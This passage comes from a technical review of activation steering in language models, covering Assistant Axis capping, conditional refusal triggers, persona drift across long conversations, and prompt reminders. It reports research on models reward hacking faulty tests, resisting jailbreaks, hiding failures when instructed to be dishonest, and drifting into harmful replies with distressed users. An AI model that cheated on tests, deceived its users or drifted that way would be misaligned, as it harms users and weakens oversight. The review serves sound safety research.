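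The original data are also consistent with this objection. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, to account for 70% of the variation among the characters. In Qwen, for instance, the third component seems to run from empathetic characters to blunt ones. A cap on the Assistant Axis doesn't keep the model at its usual point on that scale, so a capped assistant could still become colder or more effusive during a conversation.

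The researchers accept that the axis captures only one notion of the assistant. When they repeated the whole analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the main component again separated traits that suit an assistant, such as calm and methodical, from traits such as flippant and bitter. This supports the axis as the most important single direction, but not as a full description of the assistant.

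Capping more directions would be harder because the default assistant lies at one end of the main component but somewhere in the middle of the others. Holding it there would take both an upper and a lower limit on each of those other components, and every added limit would be triggered by some ordinary replies by mistake.

It is also unclear which other models the results apply to. Lu and colleagues tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters. None were reasoning models, and none were at the frontier at the time. The research on reward hacking suggests that capping can work in a reasoning model, but it used a different direction and a different kind of task.

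### Separating the cap from the direction

Anthropic says it chose capping because constantly steering models toward the assistant "risks hurting their capabilities". This is plausible, since fixed vectors have hurt capabilities in other experiments, but the experiments on the Assistant Axis can't confirm it because they include no benchmark scores for the fixed vector. Even with those scores, the comparison wouldn't be fair, because the two methods acted at different layers.

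Meek and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, although they studied reward hacking. They used the same direction, layer and tokens for both operations, and tried several strengths of each. The model attempted 30 programming tasks twice each, with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. They then gave it the original versions to check its ability.

| Direction and method | Cheated on faulty tests | Solved original tasks |
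|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% | 75% |
| Hacking direction, capped | 0–10% | 72–77% |
| Hacking direction, fixed vector | 0–3% | 70–77% |
| Written-rules direction, lower limit | 10–22% | 73–82% |
| Written-rules direction, fixed vector | 3% | 68–72% |

The ranges cover all the strengths tested. The two methods did about equally well with the hacking direction. The fixed vector didn't clearly reduce the model's ability, so there was little damage for the cap to avoid. But with only 60 runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a difference of several points.

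The written-rules direction is the closer parallel to the Assistant Axis, because the researchers wanted more of it and so set a minimum. The fixed vector reduced cheating more than the minimum did, though the minimum may have preserved ability slightly better. A higher minimum might have reduced cheating as much as the fixed vector. On the ordinary written requests, where the researchers used a higher minimum, the rates were almost the same, at 30% with the minimum and 27% to 29% with the fixed vector, compared with 42% without steering.

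Herbster and colleagues found a clearer advantage for methods that steer only some tokens. They steered Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty and compassion while the system prompt instructed it to be evasive or cold. On a 0–100 scale, honesty rose from 24 to 75 with the fixed vector, 77 with the method that moves low projections to a target, and 62 with the mirror method. Compassion rose from 25 to 78, 75 and 71, respectively. The fixed vector lowered the model's scores on all three tests of general ability. The other two methods largely preserved them, except where the target method triggered falsely under honesty steering, as described earlier.

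All of these settings pushed activations far past the boundary, so none of them amounts to a strict cap, which would have stopped there. In the honesty test, the fixed vector moved every activation by four times the distance between the average honest and dishonest answers. The mirror method was also used at four times its normal strength, which moves a token from 3 units below the boundary to 21 units above it. Since the corrections were large, the advantage in ability seems to come from leaving good tokens untouched.

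Which tokens were steered also made a large difference. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the model's replies, honesty reached just 38 to 42 with any of the three methods. In the conversation about consciousness, capping only the replies had been enough to keep Qwen near the assistant end. Perhaps a harmful instruction in the prompt is harder to overcome by steering only the replies. Comparing two methods is misleading if only one steers the prompt.

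A proper test on the assistant persona would keep the axis, layers, tokens and prompts the same and change only the steering operation. Each operation would need its own search for the best strength, because a cap would look good compared with a badly tuned steering vector. The researchers would then freeze the settings and test them on new prompts, as in *How Far Can You Steer?*. They could compare the methods at equal benefit, for example by measuring mathematics and writing performance at the strength where each method halves the number of harmful answers.

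Two extra conditions would help explain the result. One is a cap along a random direction that changes the same number of tokens by the same amount as the real cap, which would show how much the Assistant Axis itself contributes. The other would apply the real cap's corrections to randomly chosen tokens. If the real cap still reduced harm more than this shuffled version, the benefit would have to come from correcting the right tokens.

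## Experiments with conditional steering

In experiments on refusal, conditional steering has kept most of a fixed vector's benefit and barely changed ordinary answers, as long as the ordinary prompts resembled those used to set the trigger. A similar trigger has failed badly on unfamiliar prompts. Most of these experiments test whether models refuse harmful requests or answer questions correctly, so they are indirect evidence about the assistant persona.

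### A refusal vector with a switch

A vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse harmless ones, such as naming two countries that use the euro. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, by Bruce Lee and colleagues, addresses this problem with a method called CAST, which uses one vector to recognize harmful prompts and another to produce refusals.

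For the refusal vector, the researchers made 10,000 contrasting pairs by combining 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"). They recorded the activations only over the openings. For the condition vector, they had a language model write 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories. They paired each of these 4,050 prompts with a harmless instruction and averaged the activations over the whole prompt. For both vectors, they centered the activations and took the direction in which the activations varied most.

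The trigger uses the cosine measure described earlier. The researchers searched over layers, thresholds and the direction of the comparison (above or below), and kept the combination with the highest F1 score, which balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms. The best rule differed between models, so a threshold from one can't be reused in another. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the best rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. In Zephyr, it was to steer when the similarity at layer 2 was above 0.558.

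CAST checks only the prompt, so nothing the model writes can turn steering on or off during the reply.

The researchers tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that five of them refused.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: fixed vector | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: fixed vector | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
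| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46% | 100% | 91% | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46% | 77% | 70% | 1% | 46% | 2% |
| Zephyr 7B | 36% | 99% | 88% | 0% | 95% | 7% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19% | 98% | 83% | 1% | 92% | 2% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81% | 84% | 87% | 3% | 81% | 3% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the trigger was wrong. In Hermes, the fixed vector raised refusals of harmful prompts by 79 percentage points and CAST raised them by 64, or 81% as much. If the vector has its usual effect whenever CAST adds it, the trigger missed about 19% of the harmful prompts. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives a false-trigger rate of about 1.5%. Across six of the seven models, the estimates range from 17% to 24% for misses and from 0.6% to 7% for false triggers. (The calculation fails for Qwen 1.5 32B, where CAST produced more refusals of harmful prompts than the fixed vector did.)

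The test was fairly easy for the trigger. The harmful training prompts were variations on prompts from the same benchmark as the harmful test prompts, and all the harmless prompts came from one collection of everyday instructions. The criterion for refusals was also a little loose. Any reply that contained a word such as "illegal" or "harmful" counted as a refusal, even if it complied with the request and added a warning.

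Lee and colleagues also built separate conditions for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, crime and health advice. By reversing a condition, they could make a model answer only one kind of request and refuse all others. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, and generally better when the chosen category was further in meaning from the others. Persona drift may therefore be a difficult category, because it can closely resemble fiction that a user has requested.

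### The same idea on unfamiliar prompts

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no trigger with a learned matrix, Δ. It changes an activation h to h + λΔh, where λ is the steering strength. The researchers designed Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones.

To meet the first requirement, the researchers collected activations from many harmless prompts and looked for directions in which these activations have almost no component. These directions make up the null space. A matrix that responds only to the null space gives nearly zero for any activation like the ones collected. The researchers then fitted such a matrix to the harmful prompts by least squares.

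Suppose harmless prompts produce activations of (2, 0), (5, 0) and (9, 0), and harmful ones produce (3, 2) and (6, 2). The first number varies among harmless prompts, so the matrix's output can't depend on it. The matrix can instead multiply the refusal vector r by half of the second number, which gives zero for all the harmless prompts and exactly r for both harmful ones. A new harmless prompt at (4, 0.2) would receive a tenth of r. But an unusual harmless prompt at (4, 2) would receive all of it, because no harmless prompt in the sample had a second number that large.

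Real activations have some component in nearly every direction, so the researchers treated the smallest components as zero. As a result, steering slightly shifts the activations of harmless prompts even in the best case.

The researchers compared AlphaSteer with CAST and a fixed refusal vector. They used seven kinds of jailbreak built from 100 harmful questions, and several tests of ordinary ability. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

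| Method | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe but alarming questions answered | School mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 21% | 97% | 96% |
| Fixed refusal vector | 100% | 72% | 1% |
| CAST | 67% | 94% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 97% | 96% | 95% |

CAST scored zero on both mathematics tests in all three models. Sheng and colleagues think the trigger misclassified mathematics problems as harmful prompts and made the models refuse them. That can't fully explain the zeros if CAST used the same vector as the fixed method, because Llama 3.1 8B still solved 65% of the school problems with the fixed vector added to every prompt. CAST may have used a stronger vector in this comparison, or Sheng and colleagues may have tuned it badly, which is a common risk when a team runs a competing method.

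In the original tests, the trigger was wrong on a few percent of everyday instructions, but it may have been wrong on every mathematics problem. Those problems resembled neither group of prompts used to set it. A false-trigger rate therefore applies only to the kind of text used to measure it. A persona trigger set using short, friendly chats could easily fire on all poetry or all code.

AlphaSteer also depends on its sample of harmless prompts, and other researchers have found it less reliable than its designers did. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) tests a simpler method that scales the steering at each token by a single number. Across three models, this method had a better trade-off between the intended effect and MMLU accuracy than AlphaSteer did. AlphaSteer's losses were worst in Qwen2.5 7B, the model in the table. This comparison, too, was run by the designers of the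 method that did better. The single number also lets an operator see which tokens caused the steering.

Other variants change what the trigger measures or what the correction does. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes AdaSteer, which sets the steering strength from two directions, one for harmfulness and one for rejection, and SafeSwitch, which applies refusal steering only when a trained probe triggers it. ALTSTEER's own method coordinates steering toward refusal with steering toward a constructive alternative during the reply. This is closer to what a persona method needs, because someone who confides in a chatbot should get a steady, helpful answer rather than a refusal.

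### Strength set by predicted error

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, applied selective steering to wrong answers. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, to predict how wrong the model's answer would be. When the predicted error is above a limit, their method, MERA, makes the smallest change that brings it down to the limit. For a single activation, this is the same operation as a cap. (The paper's short formula for the strength uses a maximum where it needs a minimum. As printed, it would steer only activations that were already below the limit. The longer version is correct.)

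MERA's main addition is a test of whether to steer at all. The researchers tried ten limits on a separate set of examples with known answers. They accepted a limit only if it improved accuracy by more than √(ln(2K/δ) / 2N), where K is the number of limits tried, N is the number of examples and δ is the accepted risk of being misled by chance. With ten limits and a 1% risk, the improvement has to exceed 6 percentage points with 1,000 examples, or 12 with 250. If no limit passes, MERA leaves the model unsteered for that task.

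The researchers tested MERA on six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and five multiple-choice or classification tasks. They read each answer both from the model's scores at the end of the prompt and from the text it generated, which gave 60 results. MERA improved accuracy in 24 of them, left it unchanged in 34 and lowered it very slightly in two. Its best results were on spam detection, where it achieved 87% of the possible improvement. Only three of the 24 gains were on MMLU questions.

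Fixed vectors were much less predictable, and their measured effect could depend greatly on how the answer was read. In the smallest base model, a vector from a second kind of probe achieved 88% of the possible improvement on spam when the researchers read the answer from the model's scores, but reduced accuracy to zero when they read it from the generated text.

MERA's rule of steering only when it demonstrably helps would be valuable for persona work, but it would be difficult to apply because it needs labels. Someone would have to decide which of perhaps 1,000 replies were out of character, and people would disagree about many of them. The statistical guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as later use, but turns in a conversation depend on each other. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) adds that MERA is mainly designed for tasks with known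 answers, and that its evaluation didn't check whether the steered text was plausible.

### Feedback during a reply

The feedback method of Nguyen and colleagues, described earlier, works from layer to layer on averages that they compute in advance, so its results are evidence for a better way to build a fixed vector. It reduced toxic continuations in Llama 3 8B from 5.8% to 0.7%, compared with 1.8% for contrastive activation addition. The closest competitor reached 1.2%, but results varied enough between runs that the difference between 0.7% and 1.2% may not be real. MMLU accuracy was 64.5% with the feedback method and 64.3% with contrastive activation addition, against 65.3% without steering.

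Feedback over time is closer to what is needed to counter persona drift. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this kind of feedback to models that turn images and instructions into physical actions. At each step, a controller measures how far the behavior is from the target (the error). It sets the steering strength based on the current error, the sum of all errors so far and the latest change in the error. The researchers limited the strength to 20 because stronger steering made the models worse at their tasks.

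*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) examines which tokens to steer in text when an operator can steer only a fixed share of them. The simpler of its methods steers the tokens with the lowest projections. This method cannot distinguish a brief drop in projection from a lasting one because it treats each token separately.

Their second method, CLABS, keeps a running average ē of recent errors. For each token, it computes the error e, which is the target projection minus the actual one, in standard units. It then updates ē to (1 − β)ē + βe, where a smaller β gives earlier errors more weight, and steers the token with probability p₀ + κₚe + κᵢē.

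Suppose β is 0.1, the base probability p₀ is 0.1, and the weights κₚ and κᵢ are 0.1 and 0.2. If one token has an error of 2 after a stretch with no errors, the average error rises to 0.2, and CLABS steers that token with a probability of 0.34. If 20 tokens in a row have an error of 2, the average reaches about 1.76 by the twentieth, and the probability rises to 0.65. A method without memory would steer the first and twentieth tokens with the same probability.

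Eshraghi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear model, this feedback stabilizes for a known range of weights. The memory term reduces the remaining error but doesn't remove it. In experiments with two base models and three target behaviors, both methods changed behavior more than other ways of choosing the same number of tokens, and preserved fluency best. CLABS had the largest advantage when it could steer only a few tokens.

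CLABS would need two changes to work against persona drift. With a β of 0.1, its running average covers about ten tokens, which is less than a sentence. To cover five replies of 300 tokens each, β would have to be about 0.0007, and the average would have to carry over from one reply to the next instead of restarting from zero. The fixed share of tokens it steers is also unsuitable, because most conversations about code need no correction, while some about grief or consciousness may need it in every reply.

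### Problems that a trigger finds but steering can't fix

A trigger only helps if the vector corrects the cases it catches. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe detected a failure with 71.6% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on failures and on normal cases), but none of the 29 fixed steering configurations corrected the failure. This was probably because the failure's direction overlapped by 85% to 88% with computation that the model needed for the task. The probe was still somewhat useful for deciding when the model should not answer.

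*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports better results for a probe that controls when to steer. The researchers asked three models 4,000 factual questions and steered them toward answering "unknown". They compared steering with and without the probe at strengths that did equal damage on a reference group of questions. On questions where a model was wrong and uncertain, steering with the probe raised the rate of "unknown" answers by 29 percentage points in Llama, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma, compared with 25, 12 and 15 points without it. The probe therefore helped a lot in Qwen and a little in the other two models.

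In the same study, probes also transferred between models better than steering vectors did. A probe from another model kept 89% to 96% of the native probe's above-chance performance, while a vector from another model kept only 30% to 79% of the native vector's effect. Detecting a state seems to be easier than changing it. An operator who can detect persona drift but can't reliably correct it by steering could still use the detection to trigger another response, such as repeating the system prompt or suggesting a new conversation.

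### From refusal and truthfulness to persona

Measured error rates for a trigger that detects persona drift and then steers activations are hard to find. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) studies a related method, prompts that bring a simulated character back into its role, and compares their timing and content. In such simulations, drift can go toward the model's default manner instead of away from it. The paper cites earlier work in which this happened as models gradually stopped following the constraints that users had set. A trigger that fires on low projections along the Assistant Axis would miss this drift, and steering toward the assistant would make it worse.

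*Latent-IM* (2026) has a more suitable structure, although it manages the flow of spoken dialogue rather than a persona. Before each reply, a small controller uses the average activations from the conversation so far to predict what kind of move should come next, such as a question or an acknowledgment. It then determines whether to steer toward that move and how strongly. The controller keeps its internal state from turn to turn and applies no move steering to ordinary replies, which the model already handles well.

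The methods differ most in how much of a conversation can affect the decision to steer.

| Method | What sets the steering | Span of the measurement | What ends the steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Similarity to harmful prompts | The prompt, once | The end of the reply |
| AlphaSteer | Parts of the activation absent from harmless prompts | One activation | An activation like the harmless ones |
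| MERA | Predicted error | One activation | Predicted error at or below the limit |
| CLABS | Current and recent projections | About 1/β tokens | Chance, with lower odds as projections recover |
| Latent-IM | Predicted conversational move | All turns so far | A move that needs no steering |

The refusal results would carry over to persona only if drifted conversations were as easy to tell from ordinary ones as harmful prompts are from harmless ones, which is unlikely when users ask for fiction. The trigger would also have to use the model's reply to detect whether the persona has slipped, whereas the user's prompt is usually enough to show whether a request is harmful.

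The user's message might still be a useful early warning, since it largely determines where the next reply falls on the Assistant Axis. A condition vector that detects emotional disclosures or questions about consciousness could trigger steering before the model starts its reply. But it would also trigger steering in every conversation where the model would have handled such a message well on its own.

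Holding a persona is probably harder than producing a refusal, because a refusal is nearly complete after its first sentence, while a persona has to last through every paragraph. False triggers should do less damage, though. An unneeded push toward the assistant persona may only make a reply a bit drier, whereas a needless refusal leaves the user without an answer. A persona trigger could therefore be more sensitive than a refusal trigger, provided the push is gentle.

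Experiments on honesty are somewhat more relevant to persona, because honesty also has to last through a whole reply. Herbster and colleagues found a direction in Llama 3.3 70B using instructed dishonesty, then tested it on other kinds of dishonesty. Moving low projections to a target raised the model's score on MASK, an honesty test, from 54% to 81%. The same method raised the score of a copy that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice from 46% to 79%. The mirror method did almost as well in both cases. A direction and a threshold can therefore work on a problem with a different cause, which is encouraging for persona drift that no one instructed.

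Another test used a version of *Among Us*, a game in which secret impostors have to lie to the rest of the crew. Steering the impostors toward honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95%. This is an impressive demonstration of control, but lying was the impostors' legitimate role in the game. The trigger could not distinguish permitted deception from harmful deception, and requested role-play poses the same problem for a persona trigger.

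### Why gradual drift is harder to catch

A search like the one in CAST picks a threshold that separates two clearly different groups of prompts. Gradual drift falls between those groups, where the search had few or no examples. The threshold may therefore distinguish a pirate persona from the assistant very well but be no use for judging a reply that is slightly too intimate. Settings chosen on the first turn can also stop working later in a conversation, as Xenos and colleagues found for several kinds of steering.

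Averaging over a long prompt makes recent changes hard to detect. Lee and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a prompt when they built their condition vectors. Suppose a persona trigger averaged over a whole conversation in the same way and activated steering when the average projection fell below 8. If the first 4,000 tokens averaged 10 and the latest 200 averaged 2, the overall average would still be 9.6, and the trigger would miss the large recent drop. Measuring only the latest reply avoids this problem but ignores the rest of the conversation.

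A trigger that compares each reply with the previous one can miss slow drift. If the projection is 12 on the first turn and falls by one unit per turn, a rule that fires on a drop of more than 3 units never fires, even after the projection has fallen by 10. Factories have long used running totals to detect such slow changes. A trigger could add up how far each turn falls below 10, subtract any amount above 10, never let the total go below zero, and fire when the total passes 5. In this example, it would fire on the sixth turn, when the projection is 7. A single dip from 12 to 6 would add only 4 and wouldn't set it off. A fixed threshold low enough to ignore that dip would not fire on the slow decline until the eighth turn.

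The right time to start steering also differs between conversations. When Lu and colleagues tracked projections onto the first principal component of their role vectors, the projections declined over time in some therapy and philosophy conversations but were low from the beginning in others. Some writing conversations started low and then moved back toward the assistant. A trigger based on the level of the projection would steer those writing conversations even though they were already moving back, while one based on the trend would miss the therapy conversations that began low. Using both triggers would catch more drift but cause more false alarms.

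A drift trigger should therefore be scored on whole conversations, not on its accuracy on single prompts. Useful measures would be the number of turns between the first out-of-character reply and the start of steering, and the share of conversations without drift in which steering starts. People would have to mark the first out-of-character reply without seeing the projections, or their labels would only repeat what the trigger already measures. The set of conversations they label would have to include some in which the user asks for fiction.

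## Tests over many turns

Only a few studies have steered a model throughout a long conversation. In the conversations that Lu and colleagues published, the model replied much more sensibly with a cap on the Assistant Axis. In a separate comparison on honesty and compassion, a fixed vector and methods that steer only some tokens both restored these traits, but the fixed vector caused more repetition. No known test compares a fixed vector, a cap and a triggered vector in the same conversations. Most of the tests try to keep the model on a topic or maintain a single trait rather than the assistant persona.

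### Four conversations with and without a cap

Lu and colleagues compared capped and uncapped replies in four problem conversations. A person or a frontier model played the user and imitated behavior that might bring out worrying replies. The researchers then reran each conversation with the same user messages and capped activations at every token, using the setting they had chosen from the jailbreak and ability tests.

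| Conversation | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| User tells Qwen to be a broker in inside information | Gave unethical advice on request | Accepted the role, but refused or suggested ethical alternatives |
| User believes Qwen is conscious | Said the user was "touching the edges of something real" | Discussed consciousness cautiously and nudged the user toward healthier behavior |
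| User is afraid to tell anyone about a trauma | Supported a plan to live off-grid and promised to be there always | Gave emotional support and pointed the user toward other people |
| Distressed user becomes attached to Llama | Endorsed leaving the world behind | Suggested contact with others and recognized suicidal thoughts as serious distress |

In the broker conversation, the cap prevented the initial drop in Qwen's projection. In the other three conversations, the projection fell slowly without the cap, so the cap mattered most later, when the user mentioned a worried family or a wish to die.

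These improvements are large, and they occur where they matter most. But the evidence is a set of quoted replies, without rates of good and bad replies over many runs. The researchers also published these conversations because something had gone wrong in them. Because the model samples its words at random, it may do better on a second attempt even without steering. For instance, the uncapped broker's answer about the fake passport varied from run to run. Several uncapped reruns of each conversation would show how much of the improvement was luck.

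The team also used its case studies to check that the chosen setting reduced harm consistently, so the four conversations were not an entirely independent test of that setting. The capped replies were compared only with unsteered ones, and a weak fixed vector might have done just as well. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies are the best way to answer someone at risk.

### Replayed and live users

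Replaying the user's messages shows how steering changes a model's replies to the same words, but not how the conversation would have gone, because the user no longer reacts to the model. In the consciousness conversation, for instance, the user tells Qwen that it is "not just pattern matching", which is almost what the uncapped Qwen had just said about itself. The capped Qwen receives the same message in the replay, whatever it has said. Lu and colleagues found that the replayed messages didn't disrupt the conversations much.

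A replay can be too hard or too easy a test of a steering method. The replayed user keeps escalating even after a sensible answer, so a model that stays calm has passed a fairly tough test. But a replay can't show that a real user might dislike the calmer answer and push in a new direction, or give up and leave.

A test with a live user includes these reactions, but its results are harder to interpret. After the first reply, the steered and unsteered models are answering different messages, so comparing methods requires many conversations with each. The comparison can show which method leads to better conversations overall, but not how much of the benefit came directly from the steering and how much from a calmer user.

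Most live tests use a language model as the user, and that model can drift too. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) measures this drift along a direction for the user role. The researchers took 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, kept the assistant's side as recorded and had a model write the user's side. The simulated user's projection onto this direction fell over the turns, whether the model had only a goal or also a profile of the person it was playing. Demographic details raised the average projection slightly, from −1.69 to −1.65, but made the decline steeper.

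If a simulated user sounds more like an assistant by the fifteenth turn, its messages may become calmer and better organized, which would draw the tested model back toward its own assistant persona. This effect could be mistaken for the effect of steering. But the user's messages would also stabilize an unsteered control group, so a test of persona drift is more likely to understate a real difference between methods.

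Tests with human users would avoid this problem. Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, have a public demo that shows a model's activations along the Assistant Axis, but it is not a controlled study.

### Fixed vectors over ten and twenty turns

A script can avoid some of the awkwardness of a replay if its messages fit almost any reply. Xenos and colleagues used such a script to test steering Qwen3 8B toward five topics over 20 turns. After an ordinary first request, every conversation had the same 19 follow-ups, which referred to earlier replies without naming a subject. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the topic and for fluency, and a reply passed if it got at least 1 on both.

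| Method | First reply passed | Twentieth reply passed |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 93% | 80% |
| Topic named in the system prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% |
| Subtracted averages | 36% | 10% |

The team's own method, contrastive covariance steering, filters a fixed vector. Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each number in the activation at several layers. Steering with a vector made by subtracting averages, which is how the Assistant Axis is built, made the model repeat text in loops.

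The best vector also damaged the text over time. The share of replies that were on topic rose from 95% to 98%, but the share that were both on topic and fluent fell from 93% to 80%. The share that were on topic but not fluent therefore grew from 2% to 18%. A team that measured only topic would have concluded that steering improved over the conversation.

The researchers chose each method's settings on the first turn, which may explain some of the decline. They also had the model always pick its most likely next token, which makes loops more likely. A persona vector might also need less strength and do less damage. Still, the test gives a clear reason not to tune a vector on single replies and then leave it on for 20 turns. Xenos and colleagues suggest that longer conversations may need a strength that decreases over time. A cap would automatically correct less if earlier corrections kept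 later projections high.

*DIAL* (2026) tests a trained steering method over ten turns. One version compared naming the concept only in the first user message with steering every token without naming the concept again. The other version repeated the instruction in every user message. In both, steering every token kept the concept better than the prompt alone. The steered models still drifted, probably because the method had been trained only on single replies. Training on long contexts reduced the drift.

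*DIAL* tests a variant that reads its instruction from a line of text. When the line appeared only once, the variant lost the concept from the second turn onward. By the tenth turn it scored 0.12, no better than the unsteered model's 0.16. This is good evidence that steering lasts because it acts again at every token. Training a model to obey an instruction strongly doesn't help much once the instruction is far back in the conversation.

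### Fixed and selective steering in the same conversations

Herbster and colleagues come closest to comparing the forms directly. They tested a fixed vector and their two selective methods, the target method and the mirror method, on Llama 3.3 70B, using the same direction and layer for all three. A second, unsteered copy of Llama played the user and replied to the steered copy.

The honesty test had 20 scenarios of five turns. In each, the system prompt told the model to admit as little as possible about a failure, such as publishing a live access key or disabling failing tests. Some scenarios came from corporate scandals, including Theranos and the Volkswagen emissions case. Each turn, the user asked about one hidden part of the failure and pressed harder if the model left something out. The compassion test had 40 conversations of ten turns. The system prompt told the model to be dismissive,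 and the user was overwhelmed and looking for support.

| | Fixed vector | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over 5 turns | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Coherence in the honesty test | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Compassion over 10 turns | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Coherence in the compassion test | Declined | Kept | Kept |
| Repetition across turns, both tests | Most | Intermediate | Least |

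Under the fixed vector, the share of four-word sequences in a reply that were repeats rose from about 4% at the start of the compassion test to about 18% by the end. The target method caused a smaller rise, and the share stayed level under the mirror method. Someone in distress would probably notice if an assistant kept repeating the same phrases, even kind ones.

On a newer model, Qwen3.6 27B, steering again kept both traits steadier than without it. Together with the results of Xenos and colleagues, this suggests that the main long-run risk of a fixed vector is that the text deteriorates, since the trait often lasts.

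These results are less certain to apply to persona drift. The harmful instruction was present from the first turn, so the steering had to resist constant pressure but never had to detect a gradual change. A method could do well here and still react too late to gradual drift. Neither of the selective methods was a strict cap, and both tests are short compared with the 15-turn conversations in which Lu and colleagues observed drift.

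These comparisons don't include triggered vectors, although *PERSONA* (2026) describes one designed for dialogue. Before each reply, the system predicts how much to adjust each of five personality traits, on a scale from −2 to 2. It ignores any adjustment smaller than 0.5, combines the rest into one vector and adds that vector throughout the reply. The method adapts a personality to the situation, so an operator would need to give the predictor a different goal to hold the assistant persona.

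Conversations between two copies of a model with no task would be a harsher test, but neither Ko and Geiping nor Anthropic appears to have run them with steering. Capping activations in both copies might well prevent the spiritual ending, but is less likely to stop them from repeatedly thanking each other, because polite thanks are quite close to the assistant's normal manner.

### Reminders in the prompt

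Reminding the model of its persona is the obvious alternative to steering, because it needs no access to the model's activations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports the largest test of reminders, with 1,200 conversations of 28 turns (14 from each side). Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated the latest messages on 18 symptoms, without knowing which persona the student was meant to have. The paper defines drift as a decline in how consistently the student showed the assigned symptoms.

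The researchers inserted reminders either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or when the ratings had drifted past a threshold. They removed each reminder from the conversation after the next reply. Repeating the full persona description reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Reminders triggered by drift did no better than scheduled ones.

This is the best available evidence on whether detecting drift helps over a long conversation, and it is discouraging for conditional steering, though not decisive. The main advantage of a trigger is that it leaves ordinary replies unchanged. This test could show little of that advantage, because a scheduled reminder does little harm when the persona hasn't drifted. An unneeded steering vector can do more harm.

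A third kind of reminder reduced drift by 87%. When the ratings passed the threshold, another model compared them with the student's first ratings and wrote a short instruction about the behaviors that had changed. The researchers conclude that monitoring is more useful for deciding what to correct than when to correct it. The 87% figure probably overstates the benefit, because the model that wrote the instructions saw the same ratings that later determined the score. Its instructions could improve the 18 scored items without making the student more convincing in other ways. But the basic idea is sensible, because an instruction can address a specific problem. If a model has become too intimate but is still accurate, an instruction can mention the intimacy, while a vector along the Assistant Axis changes everything that goes with that direction.

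Text-based methods also seem to damage the writing less. In the 20-turn test by Xenos and colleagues, the system prompt gradually became less effective at keeping the replies on topic, but the replies remained fluent. A fair test of a cap on the assistant persona would therefore compare it with a short description of the assistant, repeated every few turns. No known study makes that comparison.

### Training a more stable character

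Developers can also try to make the character harder to dislodge. In *Open Character Training*, researchers trained three small models to take on 11 personas, such as sarcastic or loving. Each model first learned to prefer answers that a larger model had written in character. It then trained on 10,000 of its own reflections about its character and on 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it played both sides.

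The trained characters resisted adversarial prompts better than characters made with system prompts or activation steering, and their replies were more coherent and realistic. The training had little or no effect on general ability. However, the attacks used prompts to try to break a role, so the result doesn't show that a trained character would stay in character through 20 turns with a lonely user. Some of the training text consisted of long conversations, which may help.

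*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals more directly with long conversations. The researchers used a language model to judge how consistent a simulated person was, and trained the simulator to score higher. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, this reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. The same score was used for training and for measuring the improvement, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to how the judge model scores.

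The bliss ending disappeared in later generations of Claude, which is a larger change than either result. Many things changed in training between those models, so nobody can attribute the improvement to character training alone. Training and steering can also work together, since a cap would seldom need to act on a model that rarely drifts.

### A steady projection and a steady character

A cap guarantees a minimum projection at the layers where it acts, so a steady line on a graph of those layers shows only the effect of the cap. Lu and colleagues graphed an earlier layer instead, but a normal projection there still doesn't prove that the model is in its normal character. The capped Qwen behaved better and its projection stayed in the default range, but it still accepted the role of the broker rather than simply returning to being the assistant.

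In the multi-turn tests by Herbster and colleagues, the fixed vector kept the projection far higher than the two selective methods did, yet all three restored honesty and compassion. Replies under the fixed vector also became more repetitive even though its projection stayed constant. An operator who judged the methods only by projection would therefore have chosen the fixed vector, which produced the worst text.

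Steering weakens the link between projection and behavior because it can change the projection without changing the behavior. In an unsteered model, a high projection usually comes from an ordinary request and an ordinary answer, so it is a fair sign that the model is behaving well. Steering can produce the same projection in the middle of a conversation about suicide, whether or not the model's behavior has improved. Even without steering, the meaning of a projection varies with context, as Yoo and colleagues found across languages.

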